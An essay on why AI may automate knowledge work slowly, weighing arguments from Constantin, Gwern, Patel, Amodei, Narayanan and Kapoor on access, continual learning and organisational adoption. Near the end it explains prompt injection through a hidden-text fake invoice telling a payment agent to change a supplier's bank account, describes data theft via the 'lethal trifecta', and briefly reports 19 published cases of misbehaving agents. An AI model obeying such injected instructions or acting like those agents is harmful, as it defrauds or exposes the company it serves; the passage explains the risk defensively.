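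*GDPval*, like most tests of professional work, avoids these difficulties. It leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and its researchers found that models did worse when they had less context. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a newer benchmark, gives an agent the emails, chats, calendar and records of a simulated organisation, and the agent has to work out what its user needs done and then do it. This is closer to how work reaches people, but every relevant fact in the simulated organisation has still left a digital trace.

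Facts in the physical world often leave no record. If the supplier packed 480 seals and the warehouse worker copied 500 from the delivery note, every document will show the wrong number until somebody counts the seals. Sensors and cameras can record such facts, but the company has to install them first, and Constantin's identical columns show that a sensor reading can't always be interpreted on its own. Where sensors are missing or their readings are unclear, the AI has to ask a person to check.

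### Gwern's free assistant

The pseudonymous writer Gwern starts his 2024 essay *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* from the idea that few of these obstacles have much to do with AI as such. He suggests that people who can't find a use for a language model ask whether they could hand the task to a free human assistant before concluding that the model is too stupid. If they couldn't, he argues, the task is hard to outsource, and the difference between artificial and natural intelligence can't be the reason, because the human has as much intelligence as one could ask for.

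To hand off her invoice, the clerk would have to email the assistant the order and the invoice, explain how to get into the portal, and mention the 10% discount. By then she would have done most of the work herself, so even a free assistant wouldn't save her much time.

Gwern's example is a short essay on why cats suddenly bite people who are petting them. He valued it at about $100 and thought that feedback from several models had contributed less than 5% of that. Yet he believed the models of the time could probably have written it if they had been able to search his notes, imitate his style and insert the text in the right place on his website. He would have paid $100 to type one sentence and get a finished draft to approve ten seconds later. He had about ten such ideas a month, so he would have spent $1,000 a month. He was actually spending about $50, because no company offered such a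 service and setting one up himself would have been a major project.

More generally, he argues that organisations grew up without AI, so they arranged their work to fit humans. Any organisation that badly needed something only an AI could provide would have failed long ago, which is why there are so few "AI-shaped holes" to fill now. He expects automation to spread as a "colonization wave", in which companies reorganise slowly or new ones replace them. He read Constantin's essay in the same way, arguing that an employee whose career depends on nobody reading certain data will obstruct a human data scientist as much as an AI.

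If the answer to Gwern's question is no, low use of AI is poor evidence of low ability, but the AI may still lack some of the ability the job needs. Gwern imagines the assistant as an amnesiac who communicates only by email, unlike an ordinary employee. The clerk couldn't usefully hand her invoices to a stranger each morning, but she could hand them to a colleague who had been there for six months. If an AI can't become that colleague because it doesn't retain what it learns, the obstacle is partly a missing ability.

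The test can also be too pessimistic about AI. A person who has to read a briefing and reply the next day can't help with a five-minute job, but a model that replies in seconds might. Gwern's ideal service depended on that speed. When the answer is yes, the test is immediately useful because it produces a list of tasks to try giving to a model.

### Ability that the interface hides

Some of what Gwern wanted is now available in products. Mollick discusses several in One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* (2026) and argues that models have for some time been more capable than most people realise, but that chatbots make this hard to see. He cites a study in which financial professionals used a chatbot for a complex valuation. They became more productive, but long answers and offers to discuss new topics overwhelmed them, especially the least experienced, and seemed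 to cancel part of the gain.

Programmers have had better AI tools for longer because AI companies employ many of them and they build tools for themselves. Coding agents can open files, run programs and check the results. Mollick thinks other knowledge workers mostly lack an equivalent. He tried Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which can use the files and applications on a person's computer. From his phone, he asked it to check whether a graph in a presentation was up to date. It searched his computer for newer data, and when he sent it a link to a more recent paper, it cut out the new graph and put it on the slide. A website blocked one download during the task. He says Cowork makes errors when it controls a computer directly and lacks some connections to other programs.

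Mollick predicts that each better interface "will feel like a leap in AI capability" even if the model hasn't changed. This seems right for work that one person does with their own files, because that person can give the AI access to everything it needs. It is less clear that better interfaces would help with the problems Constantin describes. One of Mollick's readers objected to his praise for an AI-written morning briefing. The reader wrote that he could put one together himself in seconds because he already remembers what matters, and that he would have to triple-check the AI's version before an important meeting.

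A software company can solve an interface problem once for millions of customers. When Anthropic improves the way its agent handles spreadsheets, every user benefits. But getting the data out of one factory does very little for another.

### What a new employee does about it

New employees also start with limited access and still learn to do their jobs, so it can't be an insurmountable obstacle and probably isn't the whole problem. A new accounts clerk, for example, has no passwords, has never heard of the side agreements, and doesn't know which reports everyone ignores. One of Constantin's readers pointed out that companies could presumably give an AI at least as much access as they give their employees.

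The new clerk gets past these obstacles in fairly ordinary ways. The company has a routine for creating her account and widening her access as it comes to trust her. She asks colleagues, overhears conversations, and walks to the warehouse when a number looks odd. If she makes a bad mistake, her manager knows whom to hold responsible.

OpenAI modelled Frontier on this process. OpenAI thinks an AI "coworker" needs, among other things, an understanding of how work gets done across systems, access to a computer, feedback on what good work looks like, and an identity with clear permissions. The drop-in remote worker would need all of this too. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that introduces the idea, Aschenbrenner writes that the agent "knows everything about you and your company", which assumes away much of the difficulty. An agent that joined the company's chat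 program could read the messages there but would still miss what people say in person.

The agent could still ask the purchasing manager. Suppose it handles 2,000 invoices a month and has to ask him about 5% of them, at three minutes per answer. That is 100 questions and five hours of his time each month, which is annoying but much cheaper than a clerk. This works only if the agent asks about the right 5% and he answers honestly. Someone who explains his undocumented methods to an AI may be helping the company do without him, whereas he would usually have little to lose by training a colleague. Constantin saw employees obstruct data projects for this reason when the software was far less capable.

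Companies could also ask everyone to record more. Amazon says the engineers its cloud business sends to customers leave behind a "knowledge graph", a structured map of the customer's data that agents can consult, so that expertise no longer depends on staff who might leave. That should help with knowledge people use often enough to think of writing down, but they would probably forget to record a discount on a single order. To capture that, the company would have to record its phone calls, and the agent would then have to do the kind of search that most models failed at in Gruenbaum and colleagues' test.

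Besides a login, a drop-in AI worker therefore needs people who will answer its questions, a memory that lasts from one month to the next, someone on site who can check things in person, and the judgment to suspect an error in a record that looks correct. Software companies and employers can supply some of these today, but memory and judgment depend at least partly on the model.

### A long delay or a sudden catch-up

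The integration view is often taken to imply slow change, and Constantin expects change to come only as fast as people can negotiate and learn. She compares AI with the computer, which businesses adopted one use at a time because people in each company had to decide what to do with it. If every company has to open its systems and explain its habits separately, AI could be capable of most knowledge work for years before it does that work.

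Gwern starts from much the same facts and allows for a sudden change. He writes that models may be highly capable and still of little use to a particular person until they can replace that person altogether. An assistant who needs constant explanation saves almost no time, so small improvements are hardly noticeable. Once the assistant can find the context and make the changes without help, it takes over the whole job. Aschenbrenner expects this sudden jump, which he calls a "sonic boom", across the economy.

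Which of these happens depends largely on how much of the integration work companies must repeat for each customer. If most of it is getting technical access, software companies can solve it centrally and the catch-up could be fast. If most of it is persuading people and uncovering private arrangements, somebody has to do it again in each company, unless the AI can do that too. Another of Constantin's readers, who works in the software industry, thought in 2024 that AI would speed up data integration so much that the connections would be in place within a few years at most. New companies could avoid the problem by keeping their records from the start in a form that agents can use, but they would need time to grow and take business from the old ones.

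AI companies are spending heavily on staff who work inside customers' organisations and connect models to their data, tools and processes. OpenAI started a separate Deployment Company for this in May 2026, with more than $4 billion and an agreement to buy a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Two months later, another acquisition would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026) traces the approach to Palantir and says that Anthropic has also adopted it. The newsletter Load Bearing Tech sees the hiring as a sign that AI automation is, for now, partly failing to deliver what its sellers promised.

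That is a reasonable inference about 2026, because nobody would pay for all these engineers if the models worked without them. The need for engineers also suggests a limit on the pace of automation. OpenAI says more than a million businesses have adopted its products, so even 1,000 engineers would be only one for every thousand businesses. Most small firms don't need a visiting team, but large ones with old systems and many departments probably do.

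The spending could also end the delay. Amazon says its own engineers use AI agents to build systems for customers and have cut deployments from months to days. CIO Dive reports that teams of five or six work inside the customer's organisation at first, and that the goal is for agents to keep running there long term. A team that needs three months per customer can serve four a year, but at one week each it could serve about 50. However, Amazon gives no measurements to support its claim, and the one customer it quotes on timing, the National Football League, speaks of weeks.

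Even a deployment that takes days covers only the workflows the customer has agreed to open. A manufacturer might connect an agent to its sales records in a week but keep it out of the payment system for another two years. For AI to be doing most knowledge work by the end of 2027, companies would have to grant that further access quickly too, and in most of their departments at about the same time.

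## The case that models lack abilities, not access

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander, also compares AI with new employees, and concludes that limited access can't be the main thing holding AI back. He argues that if models were as able as people, companies would take them on as they do people, so the small amount of work models do is evidence that they lack ability.

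### The argument from hiring

Patel put this most bluntly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he called slow diffusion "cope", meaning an excuse people use to avoid facing a disappointment. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies hire and train people all the time, although hiring is a lot of trouble and a bad hire is expensive.
2. An AI as able as a person would be easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up what other copies had learned, and the company could add copies of a proven model without interviewing anyone.
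3. Companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on such an AI, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages.
4. AI companies take in only a tiny fraction of that.
5. Therefore, today's models are nowhere near as able as knowledge workers.

He borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy straight away, and an AI with the same abilities could do the same. But ability doesn't always bring access. A foreign surgeon as good as a local one can still wait years for a visa and a licence.

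The conclusion rules out only the idea that models already equal people and that slow adoption alone keeps them out of jobs. A model that falls well short of a person could still do far more than companies currently use it for. A reader who replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site gave Claude Code as an example. It took serious engineering to build and made models much more useful to programmers than a chat window did. If nobody had built it, the reader wrote, Patel would be wrongly arguing that the models were useless for coding.

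### Learning on the job

Patel thinks models lack continual learning. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he describes spending probably more than 100 hours trying to build AI tools for his own show. He asked models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10 and went on hiring people. These tasks involve only text, which he supplied, so lack of access can't explain the results.

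The low score bothered him less than the model's failure to improve with practice. His human editors noticed small things for themselves, thought about what his audience liked and became extremely good. He could rewrite a model's instructions, but he couldn't give it general feedback and expect better work the next month. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone.

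Models learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few suggestions were bad, but they improved after he showed it his own versions. The model kept none of this in the next session. Training stores a model's knowledge in its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that normally stay fixed once people start using the model. After that, it can take in new information only through its context window, which holds the material it can consider at one time. Unlike the accounts clerk, a model with fixed weights would handle the hundredth invoice from a supplier that makes side agreements just as it handled the first, unless somebody had given it a note about the agreements.

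Patel also describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses what makes people useful, which is that they pick up dozens of small skills like this in a day. It isn't worth building a training process for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task.

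Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research shares Patel's doubts about mass automation but disputes this diagnosis. Replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, does something similar. Models judge their own work less reliably and need many more examples, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He thought that some extra training on Patel's own material would probably solve the podcast problems, and that nobody had turned this into an easy product. If so, a missing tool partly explains even Patel's favourite example. Greenblatt also guessed that most useful tasks were limited by something else, such as agents getting confused, which is also a lack of ability.

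### How missing access becomes missing ability

A model might lack an ability because it has never had access to the work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies don't have the data to let them practise most things. Code is an exception because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, such as raising a funding round for a startup, the public record consists of descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on this record to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

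AI researchers usually propose two remedies. One is to make models learn more from each example, but that doesn't help where there are no examples. The other is to simulate the work, which requires a way to tell whether success in the simulation would carry over to the real work. Reed cites SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted. He also suspects that some information, such as what customers want, doesn't exist until somebody tries to sell them something.

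To practise handling the disputed invoice, a model would need thousands of real disputes, including what each clerk looked up, whom they asked, and whether the payment turned out to be right. Companies hold some of that in private records, and the rest was never written down. Lack of access and lack of ability therefore reinforce each other. Without access, the model can't practise, so it stays bad at the work, and its mistakes give the company a good reason to keep it out.

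Computer use may be an example of this. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel asks why computer use had improved more slowly than coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. Developers can let a thousand agents attempt the same programming problem in identical copies of the software, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout on its website. Developers can build replicas of common programs instead, and Patel expects rapid progress once models can build good replicas themselves. But he sees no way to do the same for winning a court case or running a business, where a single attempt can take years and nobody can replay it.

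Reed says his claim about what data AI companies have is partly a guess, and he probably overstates it when he says most of the relevant data don't exist. Office work leaves behind emails, support tickets and corrected drafts, which an AI company could buy or negotiate for. An employer can also have an agent prepare payments for a clerk to approve, and each correction becomes a training example if the employer agrees to share it. Patel complains that AI companies waste this material. He estimates that 30% to 50% of their computing power goes to serving users, which does almost nothing to improve the model.

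If Reed is right, models need time in many workplaces before they can do most work well, and faster research inside an AI company can't replace that. This challenges the AI 2027 scenario, which depends on training on some tasks carrying over to others that the model has never practised. Amodei believes it will carry over. He compares current reinforcement learning to the training of early language models, which began to generalise only when developers moved from narrow collections of text to a broad sample of the internet. Reed thinks this analogy is weak and that AI companies would have shown better evidence by now if it were true.

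### What Patel and Amodei disagreed about

Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, put the hiring argument to Amodei. Amodei replied that diffusion takes time, and not only because of the models' limits. A single programmer can start using Claude Code at once. A large company first has to get it through legal, security and compliance reviews. Its leaders must then decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Start-ups therefore adopt the product many months before a large food company does. This is good evidence for Amodei's view, because both use the same model for much the same kind of work. But it supports a delay of months, and programming is the easiest case.

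He described the spread of AI as fast, "but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $9 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025. Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion, over 5,000 times that revenue. These numbers could support either view, since he was talking about revenue growth and Patel about its level. But revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI does. If a model did a job for a hundredth of the wage, it could replace every worker in that job and the AI company would earn only 1% of what those workers had earned.

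Amodei agreed with Patel's conclusion. He said that current models weren't AGI and that if the "country of geniuses" existed, "we would know it". Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown. They still disagreed about how large that slowdown is, and neither had a measurement of it.

Patel then asked when an AI that had worked with him for six months would be as good as a human video editor who had done the same. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable model wouldn't need the six months. It would watch the earlier interviews, look through the edit history, read what viewers were saying and ask Patel and his staff questions. He guessed that this was one to three years away, with about even odds, and named unreliable computer use as an obstacle.

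Amodei also questioned whether continual learning was necessary. He said programmers rarely complain that Claude Code hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that coding is special because the existing code works as an external memory. Amodei replied that if a model can read the code and skip the months a new programmer needs, it has learned the job from its context. Both points seem right, and together they bring the argument back to access, because reading can replace months of experience if someone has written that experience down and the model is allowed to read it.

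The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already answered Patel's June essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, where he was less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress. He disagreed much more strongly with the claim that diffusion is an excuse. In response to the interview, he wrote that setting up AI would be cheap if people knew what to set up and how, but that they don't, and that even expert users miss much of what models can do. He bet that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, could learn to do most of a video editor's tasks if somebody spent as much time teaching it over six months as they would spend on a new employee, though it would need copious notes and continued supervision. The need for supervision partly supports Patel's view, because his human editors did much of their learning without him.

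### If nobody released another model

Mowshowitz also asked whether automation would keep growing if an AI pause began now and nobody ever created another frontier model (one of the most advanced models).

If automation would keep growing for years with current models, companies are using only a fraction of what those models can do. Low use would then be weak evidence of low ability, and better tools and wider access could automate a great deal more work without further research. If automation would soon level off, companies have already found most of the work these models can do, and automating the rest depends on new abilities.

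Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast in 2025 that he expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled completely, because the tasks are so valuable and collecting data on them is easy enough. Patel replied in his June essay that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Mowshowitz thinks people could automate a majority of current white-collar digital tasks with the models of early 2026 if they had ten years to adapt.

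These answers differ less than they seem to. Patel was talking about employment and the other two were talking about tasks, and he agreed that AI would take over many tasks. He and Bricken were also imagining a freeze at the models of mid-2025, which were much weaker than today's. The answer also depends on what developers can still do during the freeze. Automation will go further if they can keep building products like Claude Code around the old models. If they can also train those models on newly collected workplace data, as Bricken seems to assume, the models aren't really frozen.

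Either outcome would make it hard for AI to be doing most work by the end of 2027. If today's models would take five or ten years to spread, most of the resulting automation would come after 2027. If their use would soon level off without new abilities, those abilities would have to arrive within the next year, and companies would have to adopt them almost immediately. Mowshowitz's answer seems more plausible for tasks, given how much one coding product added to existing models. Patel's is harder to dismiss for whole jobs, because a worker who keeps the few tasks that require experience still has a job.

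### Can notes and longer contexts replace experience?

Patel's team now uses an AI agent called Grok Bot as a producer for his show, according to a sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). When an editor posts a rough cut, the agent matches Patel's comments to the right moments, suggests edits based on a file of his preferences, and sends him the best candidates for clips. Choosing clips was one of the tasks he had rated at 5 out of 10 in June 2025 and 7 out of 10 in February 2026. An advertisement is weak evidence of quality, but this one describes a written file doing part of what months of experience did before. The file hasn't fully replaced that experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), from late November, Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are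 among the most famous open questions in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor".

OpenAI is reportedly trying the same idea on a larger scale. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, which summarises a press report, it is building a data platform called Athena in which agents write down a business's rules for other agents to reuse. At the pump-seal manufacturer, one agent could record that a certain supplier gives discounts by phone, and every other agent would then ask for them. That could make a model better over time without changing its weights. The summary also mentions a customer who found OpenAI's data analysis agent too inaccurate, and it gives no results for Athena.

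Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill, as opposed to a fact. He found that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. A note can record that a supplier gives discounts by phone, but it probably can't convey a feeling for which cut will keep viewers watching. If that distinction is right, notes should help more in accounting than in video editing.

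A longer context window would preserve more than a summary does. Amodei points out that a million tokens, which are words or parts of words, would take a person days or weeks to read, and he considers longer windows an engineering problem. But they need a lot of memory. In a June 2026 essay, Patel gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an older open model, which needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. A million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes. Newer designs need less, but an hour of video also uses about a million tokens, so video of a three-hour interview would fill such a window three times over. Another of Patel's readers, who works on the problem, wrote in 2025 that models also gained less and less from each additional example in their context.

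The remaining option is to put the lessons into the model's weights. Cursor, a coding tool, already updates the model that predicts a programmer's next edit, using more than 400 million requests a day. But all those users are teaching it the same skill. Patel hadn't seen a product that learned different things for different users, because one person's work provides too few examples for ordinary training. He describes a possible solution, on-policy self-distillation, in which developers train the original model to make the same predictions as a version that has been through a long session with a user, but without having seen the session itself. The model keeps what was useful and doesn't have to memorise the transcript. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside somebody for a week and then learn from that week this way.

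Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a more optimistic forecast from Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Continual learning still hadn't met Patel's video editor test by late November.

### The argument in late 2026

The premise that companies would pay for able AI looks stronger than it did a year ago. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, reports that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its payroll in April. Anthropic doesn't pay those prices, but the comparison suggests how much AI a company will use when it finds the work worthwhile. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, adds that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most went from about $1,000 of usage a day to over $7,000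 in one summer. At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Capable AI can evidently spread very fast inside a company. But these two companies have the best models, unusually open access and a lot of work that suits AI, so their experience can't show which of these matters most. It also doesn't show that other companies will find AI easier to take on than a person. AI can read every document in minutes, which a new employee can't, but only after somebody gives it permission. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues more broadly in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone an AI company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

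Most models failed the test by Gruenbaum and colleagues even with access to every record, which gives some support to the idea that they lack abilities. Patel still believes that poor learning makes models less useful, but he has changed his mind about how long this will last. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He found it "super implausible" that automated researchers who couldn't learn as well as a child would discover how to do it. Kokotajlo had told him in June 2025 that automated research would speed up the discovery, and gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028.

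By November 2026 Patel had largely accepted this view. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a machine can check for itself. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027. He is one of the best-known advocates of the missing-abilities view, but he no longer offers it as a reason to expect a long wait.

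One suggested test is how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the large online games shop Steam by next year. Winning after long practice would be less impressive than learning quickly, and Erdil doesn't seem to think that even this would bring full automation close, as his median date for full automation is 2040.

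## The case that organisations, law and security will open the door slowly

An AI that had learned the accounts clerk's job as well as she had still couldn't pay for the pump seals until the company's owners allowed it to. Some researchers expect decisions like the owners' to set the pace of automation, and doubt that better models will speed them up much. Recent progress in AI has probably weakened this reason for doubting the 2027 date less than any other.

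### Why a working technology can take decades to spread

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call it "normal" because they think people and institutions will decide how it spreads, as they did with electricity and the internet. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they call those normal technologies too.

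The essay describes four stages by which a new technology reaches the economy. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is when a person or company decides to use a product. Finally, organisations, laws and habits have to change before the product has its full effect. For the manufacturer, the invention is a model that can work out which of two prices is right, and the innovation is an accounting program with an agent built on that model. Adoption happens when the manufacturer starts using the program, but the full effect comes only when it rewrites its rules on who may approve a payment. AI companies control invention and can speed up innovation, but adoption and the changes that follow depend on the manufacturer and the people it answers to.

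In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure. Benchmarks measure inventions, and experiments measure innovations by testing how much a product helps its users. Surveys track early adoption, and the larger changes eventually show up in economic statistics. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence only about invention, though people often cite one as a sign that jobs are about to disappear.

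Organisations, law and security could slow automation even if AI keeps improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. When the forecasters behind AI 2027 asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much as it did in 2025.

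If no new model can count against a theory, only evidence about how AI is used can test it, and that evidence arrives late. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI starts to improve itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that, which looks doubtful now that Claude leads more than a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. In July 2026 Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected models to keep improving quickly. They reported that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers had rejected the agents' papers. They still thought that people and organisations would limit the pace of change more than the models would.

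*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the main views about AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "excited" expect it to create more work for people than it removes. The "patient" expect it to displace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or longer. This third camp argues that AI can't do many long and complex tasks, that it isn't reliable enough for important ones, and that companies need years to reorganise around it.

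Better models weaken the patient camp's claims about ability and reliability, but they don't directly weaken its claim about reorganisation, which is the only one Narayanan and Kapoor's argument needs. Even the alarmed, as Tawil defines them, are mostly thinking of a decade, so they aren't committed to 2027 either. Tawil also points out that the patient could be right for some years and the alarmed right afterwards, if a research breakthrough removed the main obstacles.

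The historical evidence comes mostly from electricity and computers. Manufacturers could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but their big productivity gains came only in the 1920s. Tawil says factories took more than forty years to redesign their floors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts gained little. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor, which let the factory arrange machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, so owners whose old buildings were still sound had little reason to hurry.

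The computer took less time, but still more than a decade. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. Six years later the economist Robert Solow joked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Steam, electricity and information technology each needed new ways of organising work, according to an article in the IMF's magazine (2025).

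The comparison with electricity is good evidence about productivity but weaker evidence about replacing workers. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else saved some coal. An agent that could take over a clerk's whole job would save the company her salary, even if it reorganised nothing else. The comparison is much stronger if the agent can do only part of her job, because somebody then has to redesign the rest.

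In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better within five years. He has since withdrawn the prediction. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. According to Narayanan's slides, this doesn't seem to be because of any known ability in which radiologists beat AI. One hospital can't prove much, but it shows that heavy use of AI and rising employment can go together for years.

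Hospitals also have reasons to be careful. *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed commentary on the essay, quotes its example of a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company. The tool seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It was much simpler than today's models, so its failure is weak evidence of what they can do. But hospitals discovered the problem only by using the tool, and they will have to test better ones in the same slow way.

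### Is AI spreading faster than the computer did?

AI has gained users faster than the personal computer did. *Lab vs. Life* cites a study that found 40% of American adults using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. The personal computer had reached 20% after three years. More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT came out.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison leaves out price and hours of use. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, whereas a personal computer was expensive. The same study estimated that people used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. By that standard, they argue, AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. This was a fair point in 2024, but the figures predate today's coding agents, which can work for hours on one instruction.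 Hours of human use are becoming a worse measure, because an employee who spends ten minutes a day directing an agent may be handing over far more work than one who chats with a model for an hour.

The guide's distinction between deployment and diffusion has lasted better. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen from 11% to 12% in a year.

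The ChatGPT example also supports the other side. When GPT-5 began choosing the type of model for its users, use of the reasoning models jumped. So a badly designed menu had caused part of the lag that looked like human habit, and OpenAI could fix the menu for everyone at once. The guide also mocked a popular chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users, because growth had slowed afterwards. More than a billion people now use AI, so the slowdown evidently didn't last.

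*Lab vs. Life* suggests two more replies. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies made companies rearrange the jobs. A few companies might also adopt AI recklessly, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws, and take business from the careful ones. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can acquire every human ability, including managing other AIs. If it can, the blogger thinks that, almost by definition, no jobs will be left for people. That may be right in the long run, but until the rules changed, an AI with every skill could still be barred from using them, like the foreign surgeon waiting for a licence.

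Some people who reject the word "normal" for AI still accept much of the slow timeline. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, but that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert believes that society resists change more than in previous eras, and that AI has given most people few tangible new goods. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he writes that the AI revolution is less than five years old and could take a century.

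The comparison with computers also overlooks that companies have to decide what an AI system may do on its own, such as paying a supplier. They didn't have to decide this for spreadsheets in 1985, because the employees using them made the decisions.

### Why a company hesitates to hand over a login

Using a chatbot to draft an email risks little more than a bad email, but an agent that pays invoices needs an account in the accounting program, access to the company's email and some authority over its money.

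Fraud is the most immediate worry. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't always tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a document, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, a fraudster could send the manufacturer an invoice with white text on a white background, saying that the pump-seal supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the account number before paying. The clerk wouldn't see this text, but the agent would read it and might follow the instruction.

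People fall for fake invoices too, and a well-trained model may resist many such tricks better than a tired clerk. But an attacker who finds wording that fools one copy of a model can send it to every company that uses the same model. Having another copy check the payments is only a partial defence, since the same wording may fool both.

Attackers can use the same method to steal data. This is possible when an agent can read private records, reads material from outsiders, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A company can protect itself by removing any one of the three, but an agent that handles disputed invoices needs them all, because it reads the supplier's messages, looks up the company's own records and writes back. Agents can also do damage without an attacker. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune,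 October 2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by then.

Mistakes cost money even when nobody is malicious. Tawil notes that if a model is right 99% of the time, people may still have to check all of its work. An agent that handles 2,000 invoices a month at that rate gets 20 wrong, and nobody knows in advance which 20. Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to process an invoice and two minutes to check one the agent has processed. Checking them all takes her about 67 hours a month, compared with 200 to process them herself. The company saves two-thirds of the labour but still needs a clerk. A two-minute check would also miss the discount if the person checking hadn't overheard the phone call.

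If the agent does overpay by €600, the loss could fall on the manufacturer, the firm that sold it the accounting program or the developer of the model. Tawil lists liability for AI's serious errors among the unresolved questions. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025), which looks at India, gives unclear responsibility as one reason many AI projects stall. Organisations add AI to an existing workflow without deciding who answers for the result, and leave users to judge when to rely on the AI. An employee who would be blamed for the AI's mistake has good reason to keep doing the work the old way.

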